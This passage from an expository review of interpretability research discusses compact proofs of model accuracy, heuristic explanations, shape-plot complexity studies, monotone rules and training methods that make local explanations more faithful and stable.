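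They first worked out how one model does the task. It attends more to larger numbers, then copies the number that gets the most attention. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. Measurements on the other 150 models showed the same mechanism.

The researchers used this knowledge to write 102 *proof strategies*. Each strategy calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a model's weights and includes a mathematical argument that the guarantee is valid. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They measured understanding by *unexplained dimensions*, the number of values that would still have to be measured to describe the model fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure were correct. The table shows five of the strategies, with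 operations and dimensions rounded to powers of two.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Split the model into separate paths | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group small numbers together | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Simplify attention further | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

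Testing every input means running the model on all 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million lists, which requires no understanding of how the model works. The second strategy uses the fact that the model consists of a few separate paths. If the model gets certain lists with at most three different numbers right, it must also get the lists that mix those numbers right. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

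The third strategy also uses the attention pattern. Because attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, the proof can group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. This relies on a regularity property inside the model. Before the model converts attention to proportions, it rises steadily and almost linearly with the number's size. The same regularity lets a person describe the mechanism in one sentence. It helps people here partly because they already understand a number's size.

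Gross and colleagues conclude that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding. The evidence that they require it is stronger. Some of the shorter strategies could guarantee almost nothing until the researchers added tricks based on what they knew about the model. The guarantee for the third strategy falls from 70.2% to 34.9% without one such trick. Guarantees also tended to be better for models that more closely matched the researchers' simplified description of attention, even among proofs of similar length.

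The correlation between length and unexplained dimensions is less convincing. Both increase with the number of cases a proof has to cover, so they would rise together somewhat regardless of how well people understood the model. Most of the pattern also comes from the first three rows of the table. Unexplained dimensions are a proxy for understanding, and no one tested whether people who read a short proof could predict the model's mistakes better than people who read a long one. The researchers did learn from a short proof that one path barely depends on the last number in the list, but they say that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

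The main technical obstacle Gross and colleagues faced closely resembles the problem with multiplying layer bounds. The attention calculation involves a product of four matrices, each close to a much simpler one. A proof that simplifies them separately must allow for the four small errors combining in the worst possible way, which gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error and makes the guarantee worthless. The researchers expect this problem to be common in larger networks, because there may be no short explanation of why random errors fail to add up.

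The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the project, takes this objection further in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. ARC welcomes the finding that shorter proofs explain more, but argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. A proof has to rule out every accidental interaction between parts of a model, and it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that each digit appears a tenth of the time.

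ARC proposes *heuristic explanations*, which assume that parts don't interact unless somebody has pointed out that they do. ARC's explanation of the largest-number model estimates the model's accuracy much more closely than the proofs do, but the estimate could be wrong if there is a pattern nobody has noticed.

ARC judges such explanations by adding, in bits, how much detail they specify and how surprising the model's behaviour still is to someone who knows those details. Its example is a circuit with eight yes-or-no inputs that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs gives one bit of surprise, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last step is an "or" adds one bit of detail but reduces the total to about 107 bits. Noticing that half of the circuit computes the opposite of the other half reduces the total to 23 bits, because "A or not A" is always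 true.

That explanation is also easy for people to understand, but this doesn't affect its score. ARC wants computers to search for explanations and use them to check a model's behaviour, so people don't need to be able to read them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how researchers can also use compact proofs to grade explanations found by other means. A more accurate explanation should give a better guarantee, and a simpler one should give a shorter proof.

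### Finding where two models disagree most

Verification is much easier when a model is built with a simple structure. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes assessing a model's safety by its *maximum deviation*, the largest difference between its output and a reference model's over a set of inputs. The paper argues that maximum deviation is easier to compute for models with interpretable structure.

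Additive models show why. Suppose we compare the apartment formula with a second one:

price = $400,000 × bathrooms + $900 × square feet − $260,000

The original price minus this one is $100 × square feet − $50,000 × bathrooms. We can find the extremes of this difference one feature at a time. For apartments with one to three bathrooms and 300 to 3,000 square feet, the largest difference is $250,000, for a 3,000-square-foot apartment with one bathroom. The same method works when each feature contributes a curve instead of a straight line. With 100 features and 50 possible values for each, a computer has to check 5,000 values instead of 50¹⁰⁰ combinations.

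Decision trees are also easy to compare, even though their outputs can change abruptly. Each leaf gives a single output, so comparing two trees with 1,000 leaves each means checking at most a million pairs of leaves. Neither case requires a small Lipschitz constant.

The search uses the structure of these models without anyone having to understand them, but it also finds the input where the models disagree most. An estate agent who knows nothing about either formula can see that a 3,000-square-foot apartment with one bathroom is very unusual and judge whether a disagreement about its price matters.

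## Curves with few turning points

In an additive model, each feature contributes one curve, so someone who looks at a plot of every curve has seen the whole model, without anyone first fitting a simpler function to it. If regularity helps people directly, it should help here, because a more regular model has more regular plots.

Turning points are also easier to interpret than slopes. Many additive models pass the sum of the curves through a fixed conversion, set by what *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls a *link function*. A medical model may convert a sum s into a probability with 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A feature that adds 1 to the sum then raises one patient's risk from 1% to about 2.7% and another's from 50% to 73%. Readers therefore can't tell from the slope of a shape plot how much the probability changes unless they also know the rest of the patient's score. But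 the probability always rises with the sum, so with the other features held fixed, it peaks exactly where the curve does.

### How much effort a plot seems to take

Kruschel and colleagues fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 real datasets, producing 1,120 shape plots. They picked 144 with a wide range of shapes, put them on standard axes and removed anything that identified the features. They recruited 83 people online and excluded 26 who failed to answer all five questions on a test of reading line graphs. The other 57 each rated the mental effort of 32 plots from 1 to 9, so every plot had at least 12 ratings. The researchers then tried to predict each plot's average rating from one computed measurement at a time.

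| Measurement | Variance explained | Variance explained by its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of turning points | 73.2% | 86.4% |
| Visual chunks (stretches between reversals) | 69.1% | 85.7% |
| Degree of the simplest polynomial that fits closely | 57.5% | 73.5% |
| Average distance between turning points (inverted) | 48.4% | 69.5% |
| Length of the curve | 61.2% | 69.4% |

Taking logarithms helped because each additional turning point matters less than the one before. The best formula was

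effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + number of turning points)

The first turning point adds almost a full point to the predicted rating, while the twelfth adds about 0.11. Kruschel and colleagues apply the formula to three plots of the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 turning points and get ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. The difference between the first two ratings is about as large as the formula's average error, so the formula can be used to distinguish a jagged plot from a fairly smooth one, but not to reliably rank plots with similar ratings.

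A curve always has one more stretch than it has reversals, so the two counts should predict effort equally well before taking logarithms. They didn't in Kruschel and colleagues' study, so the programs that counted them must have treated some reversals differently. The result therefore seems to be a weaker challenge to the use of visual chunks in earlier research on graphs than the researchers think.

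People also made 456 choices about which of two plots was more demanding. They picked the longer curve 78.3% of the time and the curve with more turning points 75.4% of the time. However, 9% of the pairs had equal numbers of turning points, and in the remaining pairs people picked the curve with more turning points about 83% of the time.

The 86.4% figure describes averages over at least a dozen people, and individuals disagree much more. Even the average ratings predicted only 80.3% of the choices between two plots. The ratings are also self-reports about unlabelled curves. If a plot of electricity demand by hour had a morning peak and an evening peak, a reader who knew what it represented would expect both.

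The count also doesn't depend on the height of the wiggles. The earlier function sin(100x)/100 has 32 turning points, which gives a predicted rating of 6.5. Its plot is full of waves if the vertical axis fits the curve tightly, but looks like a flat line if the axis runs from 0 to 1. A staircase that only rises has no turning points however many steps it has, so its predicted rating is 1.7, the same as a straight line's.

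In a preliminary analysis, Kruschel and colleagues found that more people made mistakes when reading values from plots with a higher predicted effort. In one of their example questions, the reader has to find the input furthest from 26 that gives an output of 10. A curve that only rises reaches 10 at most once, but a curve with six turning points can pass through it seven times, and the reader has to find all the crossings to know which is furthest away. Fewer turning points would make this question easier even for someone who finds both plots equally pleasant to look at.

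### Reading and using a whole model

A real model has several plots, and people have to keep track of all of them. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tested people on sets of graphs that explained predicted house prices in Boston. They estimated the difficulty of a whole set by adding up its visual chunks:

load = Σ (turning points + 1) + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

The sum covers the curved graphs. The bars come from a more compact display, which shows each straight-line effect as a single bar marking its slope.

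COGAM produces sets of curves with a lower load. It fits the curves by minimising the squared prediction error plus a penalty, λ∫f″(t)² dt, for each curve. A straight line has a penalty of zero, and a larger λ makes the other curves bend less. COGAM also removes the features that predict the price worst and straightens the curves of features whose relationship with the price is already close to linear. It tries many combinations of these changes, and the developer chooses among the results by load and accuracy.

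To estimate α and β, Abdul and colleagues timed 305 people as each memorised one of 27 sets of graphs. Their fitted weights imply that an extra bar added about 5% to the reading time, an extra straight-line graph about 7%, and an extra curved graph with a typical number of chunks about 14%.

This doesn't show that turning points slow people down. When Abdul and colleagues included the number of curved graphs and the number of chunks as separate factors, each additional chunk was associated with a reading time about 7% *shorter*. That estimate is unreliable because sets with more curves nearly always had more chunks, which made the two effects hard to separate. They then combined the factors into one positive weight per chunk and got α = 1.83, so a straight line counts as 1.83 chunks, while a gently bending curve with no turning points counts as one. They suggest that people take in several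 chunks of a curve together, but it would still be odd if bending a straight line slightly made it easier to read.

In the main experiment, each of the 398 participants saw one of three explanations: bars only, a COGAM mixture of bars and smoothed curves, or a full additive model with many curves. The researchers chose a mixture that was about as accurate as the full model and, by their estimate, about as easy to read as the bars.

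People took longest to study the full set of curves and did worst at redrawing it from memory. One participant said some of the curves looked much like random noise. People shown the mixture did about as well on both measures as people shown the bars. When people only had to match a shape to the name of its feature, all three groups did equally well, getting about three out of four correct.

The order reversed when people could see the explanation again and were asked how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another. Those with the full set of curves answered most accurately and those with only bars answered least accurately, even though the full set of curves was the most irregular explanation and the hardest to remember.

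The chart format probably explains part of this reversal. People can read two heights off a curve and subtract, but with a bar they have to multiply the slope it shows by the size of the change. One participant complained that this left them doing much of the maths. A straight line drawn as an ordinary graph would also let people read off two heights, but none of the three explanations in the main experiment consisted of straight-line graphs, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would answer such questions better with smoother curves.

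The evidence on how people experienced the explanations is weaker. Self-rated effort didn't differ significantly between the groups, although study time and recall did. Each person saw only one explanation, whereas Kruschel and colleagues' participants could compare dozens of plots. The paper is also inconsistent about ease of understanding. It reports a test in which people rated the bars and the mixture as easier to understand than the curves, but then describes the bars as the hardest.

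Only about one in five people who attempted the main experiment passed its screening test on reading charts. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users aren't qualified to interpret explanations like these. Smoothing the curves wouldn't help a reader who struggles with any graph.

### The curves people expect

Smoother curves may be easier to remember partly because people don't have to store every point. They could remember the two ends and the turning points and fill in the rest. For a curve with three turning points, they would need to remember five points. This works only if the parts they fill in resemble the real curve, which depends on what shapes they expect.

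*The Human Kernel* (Wilson, Dann and colleagues, 2015) tested this using *Gaussian processes*, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to whole curves. One setting, the length-scale, controls how far you have to move along the horizontal axis before the curve changes much. The researchers showed people five points and seven curves consistent with them, from very smooth to very wiggly, and asked which curve fitted best. Fifty people ranked the curves for each of four sets of points.

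The curve with the statistically best length-scale received 37% of the first-place votes. The function that had generated the points and two smoother alternatives received between 15% and 18% each. The three wiggliest curves together received less than a fifth.

Someone with these expectations will often guess correctly between two known outputs of a smooth model, but will probably miss the wiggles in a wiggly one. They may even expect too much smoothness. Wilson and colleagues found that the statistically best length-scale tends to be longer than the true one, which gives a smoother curve, and that people preferred this curve to the function that had produced the points.

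People also think that smooth functions are more predictable. In *Assessing the Perceived Predictability of Functions*, Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2015) showed 47 people 50 scatter plots each and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, how well they could predict a new point. The plots varied in smoothness, random noise and number of points. The roughest functions were so jagged that they had no definite slope anywhere. On average, a person's ratings correlated 0.36 with smoothness, −0.24 with noise and only 0.06 with the number of points. People therefore tended to rate a smooth but noisy function as more predictable than a rough one without noise.

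A correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, and participants in this experiment did not have to predict anything. But their impressions had some basis, since they gave lower ratings to the kinds of function for which Schulz and colleagues calculated that an ideal learner would make larger errors.

People can also use patterns that aren't smooth. Wilson and colleagues asked 40 people to continue a sawtooth and a staircase, both of which have sudden jumps. Some continued the patterns convincingly, while standard Gaussian processes did badly with them. People seem to look for simple parts that they can combine, such as a steady trend plus a repeating wave. In *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (2016), Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues found that people preferred continuations with this kind of structure. In the group's later experiments, described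 in *Compositional inductive biases in function learning* (2021), people also remembered such functions better and judged them more predictable.

Counting turning points is an imperfect way to measure a curve's difficulty because it ignores whether they follow a pattern. If a regular wave and an irregular scribble each have 32 turning points, Kruschel and colleagues' formula predicts the same effort for both. But a person can remember the wave as "sixteen equal waves" and work out any part of it, whereas remembering the scribble means remembering 32 separate heights and positions.

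### Curves that never reverse

A monotone curve has no turning points, which helps even a person who can't see the plot. Suppose a model never lowers an apartment's price for having more space, and it prices 700 square feet at $790,000 and 800 square feet at $890,000. With the other features unchanged, its price for 750 square feet must be between those two prices. The person can work this out without a Lipschitz bound or a measure of distance.

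Allowing even one turning point removes this guarantee. The price could rise to $5 million at 750 square feet and come back down by 800. Anyone looking at the plot would notice such a peak at once, so limiting the number of turning points mainly helps people who have the plot. Monotonicity also has limits when several features change. If an apartment gains floor area but loses a bathroom, knowing that both features raise the price isn't enough to tell whether the price goes up or down.

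In the experiments on monotonicity, researchers asked medical experts whether they would accept a model. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, trained a program to write short lists of rules for detecting early dementia from memory tests and other patient data. Without restrictions, the program sometimes treated wrong answers as a sign of health. One rule classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. The researchers then required the rules to be monotonic, so that a mistake could only count towards impairment. Average accuracy was 90.7% with this restriction and 90.6% without it.

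Two neurologists rated 16 rule lists made with the restriction and 16 made without it, on a scale from 0 to 10, for how willing they would be to follow them. The first neurologist's average rose from 3.25 to 5.56 with the restriction, and the second's from 0.25 to 2.38. The first had worked on the project for about a year and knew that its purpose was to produce comprehensible rules, but the second didn't. The second neurologist's willingness was more strongly correlated with the number of monotonicity violations (0.62 in absolute value) than with the number of tests in the rules (0.02).

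In discussing plausibility, Fürnkranz and colleagues cited a later study, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001). It added a second medical dataset, on the risk of intellectual disability. The monotone rules were at least as accurate as the others, and experts again preferred them on average.

These results support monotonicity as a way to make rules acceptable, but willingness to follow a rule isn't one of the five tests of understanding. The experts might have been able to apply both kinds of list equally well. They may also have cared only about the direction of each effect. Pazzani and colleagues could have tested this second possibility, because they also trained equally monotone rules with every restriction reversed, so that, for example, greater age counted as evidence against dementia. Those rules were 88.1% accurate, but the neurologists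 didn't rate them.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models that include terms for pairs of features, argues that smooth curves are interpretable even without the constraint in an earlier model, which forced some features to have monotone effects. It supports this with plots from four datasets, on which its model explains between 65% and 98.5% of the variance. Those percentages measure how well the model predicts, so readers have to judge by eye whether the plots are interpretable.

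### When smoothing hides something real

Shape plots can reveal mistakes in a model or its data, and smoothing can remove the evidence. This is a concern in medicine, where Caruana and others have built additive models to predict the risk from pneumonia. Suppose a hospital measures blood oxygen only in patients who look ill, and its software records the average value for everyone else. Many healthy patients will then have the same recorded value, so the shape plot for oxygen will have a narrow dip in risk at that value. A doctor who sees the dip will suspect a problem with the data.

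Smoothing could make this dip look medically plausible. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes an additive model that smooths its curves by replacing each value, three times over, with a weighted average of 60% the value itself and 20% each neighbour. A dip one step wide keeps only 36% of its depth, so a dip of 10 points becomes a shallow valley of 3.6 points. A doctor could easily read the valley as a real benefit of average oxygen levels.

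In this case the smoothing changes the model as well as the plot, so the plot still shows what the model does. Smoothing is more misleading if it changes only what people see. *Agentic-imodels* gives an example in which the displayed formula has a single slope of 1.54 for one feature, but the hidden model has a threshold. A person who trusts the formula will make wrong predictions about the hidden model near the threshold.

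A rule for deciding when a curve is "straight enough" can miss a large jump. One version of the smoothed model in *Agentic-imodels* shows a feature as a linear term if a straight line explains more than 70% of the variation in its curve. A curve might add nothing to a patient's risk score below age 70 and 4 points from 70 onwards. If the patients' ages are spread evenly from 50 to 90, the best straight line explains 75% of the variation, so the model would show this step as a straight line. That line gives a patient aged 71 only 0.3 points more than one aged 69, when the real difference is 4 points. The jump could reflect a treatment that the hospital stops offering at 70.

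Jagged plots can mislead people as well. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) notes that developers usually divide each continuous feature into bins, which makes the shape function a staircase. Even if risk rises gradually with age, the plot will show jumps at the edges of the bins. Other irregularities arise by chance from the sample. Pazzani and colleagues explain that the program chose the later tests in each rule using only the few patients who had satisfied the earlier ones, so chance patterns were more likely to look informative. When smoothing or a monotonicity restriction removes such patterns, the model reflects the real relationship more accurately.

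Defenders of simplification reply that developers can limit how much accuracy they give up. If a wiggle reflects something real, removing it should make predictions worse on new data. Abdul and colleagues calculated this trade-off for four datasets. On two of them, they found mixtures that were as accurate as the full curves, with an estimated load as low as that of the bars. On a third, lowering the load reduced accuracy. On the fourth, the straight-line model was slightly more accurate than the full curves.

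The reply works well for patterns that affect many cases, but rare ones barely change average accuracy. Suppose 1% of patients have a missing oxygen measurement, and the model's typical error is 10 points, so its mean squared error is 100. Removing the 10-point dip raises the mean squared error only to 101. A developer who allows a 2% increase in error would accept the simpler curve and never learn about the missing data.

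People also disagree about which details are worth keeping. In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2026), Proma and Rosen asked 30 people to simplify nine line charts for small screens. When people could choose freely among six techniques, no technique was used for more than 26% of the final charts of either stock prices or wind speeds. The two techniques chosen most often for stock prices both preserve prominent peaks. The study measured preferences, so it doesn't show which charts people would have understood best.

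A better safeguard for additive models is to compare each simplified curve with the original and report the largest gap. In the oxygen example, this would reveal a gap of 6.4 points at exactly the average value, however few patients were affected. The sum of the largest gaps for all the features is also an upper limit on how far the two models' total scores can differ for any patient. The comparison can't determine whether the dip comes from the patients' health or the hospital's record-keeping, so someone who knows the hospital still has to look at the original curve.

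## Models that are nearly linear around each input

Shape plots show a whole model only if it is additive, and most neural networks aren't. A common alternative is a *local linear explanation*, which gives a separate linear formula for each case. A bank might tell an applicant that, for someone in their position, an extra $1,000 of income would raise their score by two points. This is useful only if the model is nearly linear around that applicant. Developers can train a model to behave this way.

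### Training a model to fit its explanations

Plumb and colleagues developed a training method for this called ExpO (explanation-based optimisation). Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its prediction error. ExpO adds a penalty, which it calculates for each training input x in four steps:

1. Choose m random points close to x.
2. Run the model on each of them.
3. Fit a linear function to the m outputs by least squares.
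4. Take the average squared difference between the model's outputs and the linear function's.

Training then minimises the average, over all training inputs, of

prediction error + γ × misfit

where the misfit is the result of step 4 and γ controls how much it counts. The misfit varies smoothly with the network's parameters, so standard training methods can reduce it. Without the prediction error, the model could get a perfect score by returning the same output for everything.

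The fit needs more points than the linear function has coefficients. Otherwise, the function can usually match every point exactly, which makes the penalty zero whatever the model does. Fitting is also slow when there are many features, so Plumb and colleagues offer a faster version that varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. This version can't detect some interactions. For example, bathrooms × square feet is linear in each feature separately, so it gets no penalty.

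Plumb and colleagues judge the finished model by two proxy measures. *Fidelity* is the average squared error F introduced earlier, and *stability* is how much the explanation changes between x and its neighbours:

S(f, e, Nₓ) = E[‖e(x) − e(x′)‖²]

Here e(x) is the list of coefficients in the explanation of x, and x′ is again a random neighbour. Lower is better for both.

Plumb and colleagues tested ExpO on seven regression datasets and one medical dataset. They produced the explanations with existing programs, including LIME, which fits a linear function around a single input. On house prices, ExpO reduced the error of LIME's explanations from 0.140 to 0.057 and their instability from 0.0047 to 0.0012, while the prediction error hardly changed. They describe the smallest improvements as around 25%, though a few in their results are closer to 18%.

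### Steepness and curvature

Three functions on the interval from −1 to 1 illustrate Plumb and colleagues' earlier point that steepness alone doesn't make a function hard to explain locally. The last column gives the error of the best linear explanation over the whole interval.

| Function | Lipschitz constant | Fidelity error |
|---|---|---|
| 50x | 50 | 0 |
| 50x + sin(100x)/100 | 51 | about 0.00005 |
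| \|x\| | 1 | about 0.083 |

The function |x| has by far the smallest Lipschitz constant but the worst explanation. Its best linear approximation is a horizontal line at 0.5, which doesn't show the V shape.

A small Lipschitz constant guarantees a small error even for an uninformative explanation. Plumb and colleagues draw the neighbours of x from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each rescaled feature. If L = 1, the variance of the output among those neighbours is at most 0.1² = 0.01. An explanation that gives every feature a coefficient of zero and always predicts the neighbours' average output therefore has an error of at most 0.01. It is accurate because the output hardly changes near x, but a person can't learn from it which features matter.

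The paper's appendix compares ExpO with two standard penalties on the size of a network's weights, l₁ and l₂. On house prices, the error of LIME's explanations was 0.14 with no penalty, 0.13 with l₁ and 0.12 with l₂. On wine ratings, it was 0.033, 0.034 and 0.047, compared with 0.0025 for ExpO. Plumb and colleagues conclude that standard penalties have very little effect on interpretability as they measure it. But none of these networks had a direct limit on its Lipschitz constant, and the size of the weights is only a rough guide to that constant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that steepness doesn't matter, although the mathematical argument for that claim is convincing.

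For functions with second derivatives, the relevant quantity is curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most M per unit of distance, the tangent at x misses f(x′) by at most

M · ‖x′ − x‖² / 2

The function 50x has M = 0, while sin(100x)/100 has M = 100 despite its gentle slopes.

A line fitted over a neighbourhood can be a better explanation than the tangent. The function x + sin(100x)/100 has a slope of 2 at x = 0 and a slope of 0 at about x = 0.031, but a line fitted to the whole interval from 0 to 1 has a slope close to 1. Plumb and colleagues prefer fitted lines because a developer can choose the width of the neighbourhood. The right width depends on the size of the change a person wants to predict. A slope of 1 accurately predicts the effect of increasing x by 0.5. But if x starts at the point where the slope is 0 and increases by only 0.01, the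 predicted rise is about six times the actual one.

### The house-price experiment

Plumb and colleagues tested whether better scores help people by recruiting 60 people online for the price-raising task described earlier. Each person saw two models side by side, one trained with ExpO and one trained normally, both starting from the same house. The screen showed each feature as a numbered item with the size of its expected effect. Pressing "+" changed the feature in whichever direction the explanation predicted would raise the price. People then saw the new price and a new explanation. They did this for five rounds, and the researchers analysed results from 54 people.

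| | ExpO model | Ordinary model | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps to reach the target | 8.00 | 11.45 | |
| People who found its explanations more useful | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| People who said its price changed more as expected | 26 | 11 | 17 |

The difference in steps is statistically significant (p = 0.001), as are the two sets of preferences (p = 0.012 and p = 0.042). The six people excluded each had at least one round among the longest 1%, which Plumb and colleagues attributed to random clicking. If some of those rounds were long because the explanations were misleading, excluding these people could have made ExpO's benefit look smaller than it was.

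This is one of the few experiments to change a model's regularity and then measure what people can do. People clearly did better, but it is much less clear that they understood the model better. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the researchers hid the feature names so that nobody could use what they knew about houses. They also kept the experiment short so that people wouldn't learn, for example, that the explanations for item 7 were unreliable. These precautions were sensible, but knowing where an explanation fails is part of understanding a model, and the experiment was designed to keep people from learning that. The number of steps per round didn't change much over the five rounds, so there is no sign that people learned how either model worked.

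A simple algorithm also finished sooner with the ExpO model. It gives each item a score,

sᵢ = −λ · | |cᵢ| − |y − t| |

where cᵢ is the item's coefficient in the explanation, y is the current price and t is the target. It then picks an item at random, with probability proportional to e to the power of the score. Suppose λ = 10 and the price is 0.5 below the target. An item with an expected effect of 0.5 has a score of 0 and an item with an effect of 0.2 has a score of −3, so the algorithm is about 20 times more likely to choose the first. The randomness stops it from going round in circles.

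Plumb and colleagues reasonably see this as further evidence that the explanations are more useful. But the algorithm uses no information about the model beyond the current numbers, so its success also shows that the task doesn't require any deeper understanding. People may have done better simply because the directions they followed were more accurate.

Accuracy may not fully explain the results, because ExpO also tends to make explanations sparser. In one house-price example, the ordinary model's explanation had 11 nonzero coefficients after rounding to one decimal place, while the ExpO model's had seven. In five further examples, eight or nine features had an effect of at least 0.1 in the ordinary model, compared with seven in the ExpO model. People therefore probably had fewer items to consider.

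In the same five examples, the largest coefficients also differed, ranging from 0.31 to 0.36 for the ordinary model and from 0.43 to 0.47 for the ExpO model. If the coefficients in the experiment were similar, someone who always chose the item with the largest effect would have moved the price about 40% further per step with the ExpO model, even if both explanations were perfectly accurate. This would account for nearly all of the difference in the number of steps, and the larger effects would have helped the algorithm too. Accuracy probably still mattered, because one participant complained that the ordinary model's predictions "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed". A fairer test would use two models whose features have equally large effects.

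The experiment also had no group without explanations. Even people who ignored the numbers depended on the explanation, because it determined what the "+" button did. We therefore can't tell whether the ExpO model would have been easier to use by trial and error.

The ExpO models seem to have been close to linear everywhere, not just around each input. In five wine examples, the coefficient for alcohol was always 0.30, and the coefficient for volatile acidity was always −0.22 or −0.23. Someone who saw a few of these explanations might learn one formula for the whole model, as people seem to have done with the two-feature apartment formula. They could then predict the model's outputs without further explanations. That would be much better evidence of understanding than finishing a task in fewer steps.

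### Smooth models and stable explanations

Another argument for regularity is that smooth models have more stable explanations, even if nobody trains them for that purpose. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, prove this for several kinds of explanation. The simplest kind measures a feature's contribution by removing the feature:

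φᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to zero)

Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant L and two inputs are a distance D apart. Their outputs differ by at most LD, and so do their outputs after removing the feature, so the two contributions differ by at most 2LD. Taking all d features together gives

‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ 2√d · L · ‖x − x′‖

The same limit applies to SHAP, a widely used method that averages a feature's contribution over all combinations of the other features.

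Networks are often steep in a few places, so Khan and colleagues also use a weaker condition, *probabilistic Lipschitzness*, which requires the Lipschitz inequality to hold for most pairs of similar inputs instead of all. Explanations are then stable for most pairs too. For SHAP, though, the model also has to be smooth on inputs with some features set to zero, such as an apartment with no floor area, which may resemble nothing in the training data.

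Khan and colleagues trained the same network with a strong limit on its Lipschitz constant, a weak limit or none. Stronger limits made explanations more stable. But the researchers measured changes in explanations in absolute terms, and halving a model's output halves its explanations and any differences between them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from smaller values in the explanations rather than from greater consistency in which features matter.

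The result also depends on the explanation method. LIME can optionally sort each feature's values into bins. Two people aged 39 and 40 can then fall into different bins and get completely different explanations, however smooth the model is. Khan and colleagues warn that limiting the Lipschitz constant "is not enough" to make a model transparent and interpretable.

A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee that an explanation consisting of the input gradient is stable. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) states a theorem that it does, but sin(100x)/100 is a counterexample. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1, yet its slope goes from 1 to −1 as x goes from 0 to about 0.031. The function sin(1,000x)/1,000 also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and its slope reverses ten times as fast.

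Another of their theorems uses the right condition, which is limited curvature. It shows that within a small distance δ of x, the gradient changes by at most about δ times the curvature in the most curved direction (the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). Limiting curvature therefore makes a tangent both more accurate and more stable. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers with a penalty on curvature, then searched for tiny changes to 500 photographs that would alter the explanation but not the prediction. The penalty made the explanations much harder to alter.

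They also study how to stabilise explanations without retraining the model, by averaging the gradient over many random points around x. They prove that this average is the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model. If the random points have a standard deviation of 0.1, blurring removes the waves of sin(100x)/100 almost completely, so the explanation gives a slope of nearly zero everywhere. This explanation is very stable and describes the overall trend correctly, but it is wrong about the effect of most small changes to x.

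### Networks that supply their own explanations

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, make the explanation part of the model. In its main form, a self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where the hᵢ are a small number of concepts and the θᵢ are coefficients that the network recalculates for each input. The concepts can be the original features or patterns that the network learns, such as a diagonal stroke in a handwritten digit. The explanation is the list of concepts with their coefficients.

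Writing a model as θ(x) · x doesn't by itself make the coefficients meaningful. The function x² has this form with θ(x) = x, so at x = 3 the coefficient is 3. But the output there rises at a rate of 6, so someone who used the coefficient to predict the effect of a small change would predict only about half of it. Dividing an apartment's price by its floor area has the same problem, because the average price per square foot can differ from the price of one more square foot.

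Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore add a penalty during training. When the concepts are the original features, it is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the input gradient. For x² the penalty is 3 at x = 3. It is zero if the coefficients don't change around x, since the model is then exactly linear there.

On handwritten digits, the network's accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest version. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured stability by searching near each input for the point whose explanation differed most relative to its distance from that input. Explanations from self-explaining networks were consistently more stable than those from LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. In one test, adding faint noise to an image changed an ordinary network's predicted probability by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the other methods' explanations.

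They describe the penalty as a trade-off between accuracy and stability, "and therefore, interpretability". They didn't test whether people can understand the explanations, and offer only example images as evidence. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) reports growing interest in networks of this general kind and sorts them into five groups, by whether their explanations use feature scores, functions, concepts, typical examples or rules.

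Plumb and colleagues compared a self-explaining network with ExpO on data about breast cancer. With ExpO, they could train a model that was more accurate than the network, or one that was equally accurate and that LIME explained better. But a self-explaining network provides its own explanations, so it doesn't need LIME. Those explanations had a fidelity error of about 0.00003, roughly 100 times smaller than LIME's error on the equally accurate ExpO model, while their instability was almost 90 times greater. Plumb and colleagues call these numbers "generally comparable", but which model has the better explanations depends on whether fidelity or stability matters more.

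### Stable explanations that are wrong

Explanations are easy to make stable if they don't have to be true. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that a program that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable, however wrong that explanation is. A bank could tell every applicant that only income matters, and S would be zero even if the model ignored income. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) similarly warns that naively minimising sensitivity leads to a constant, trivial explanation.

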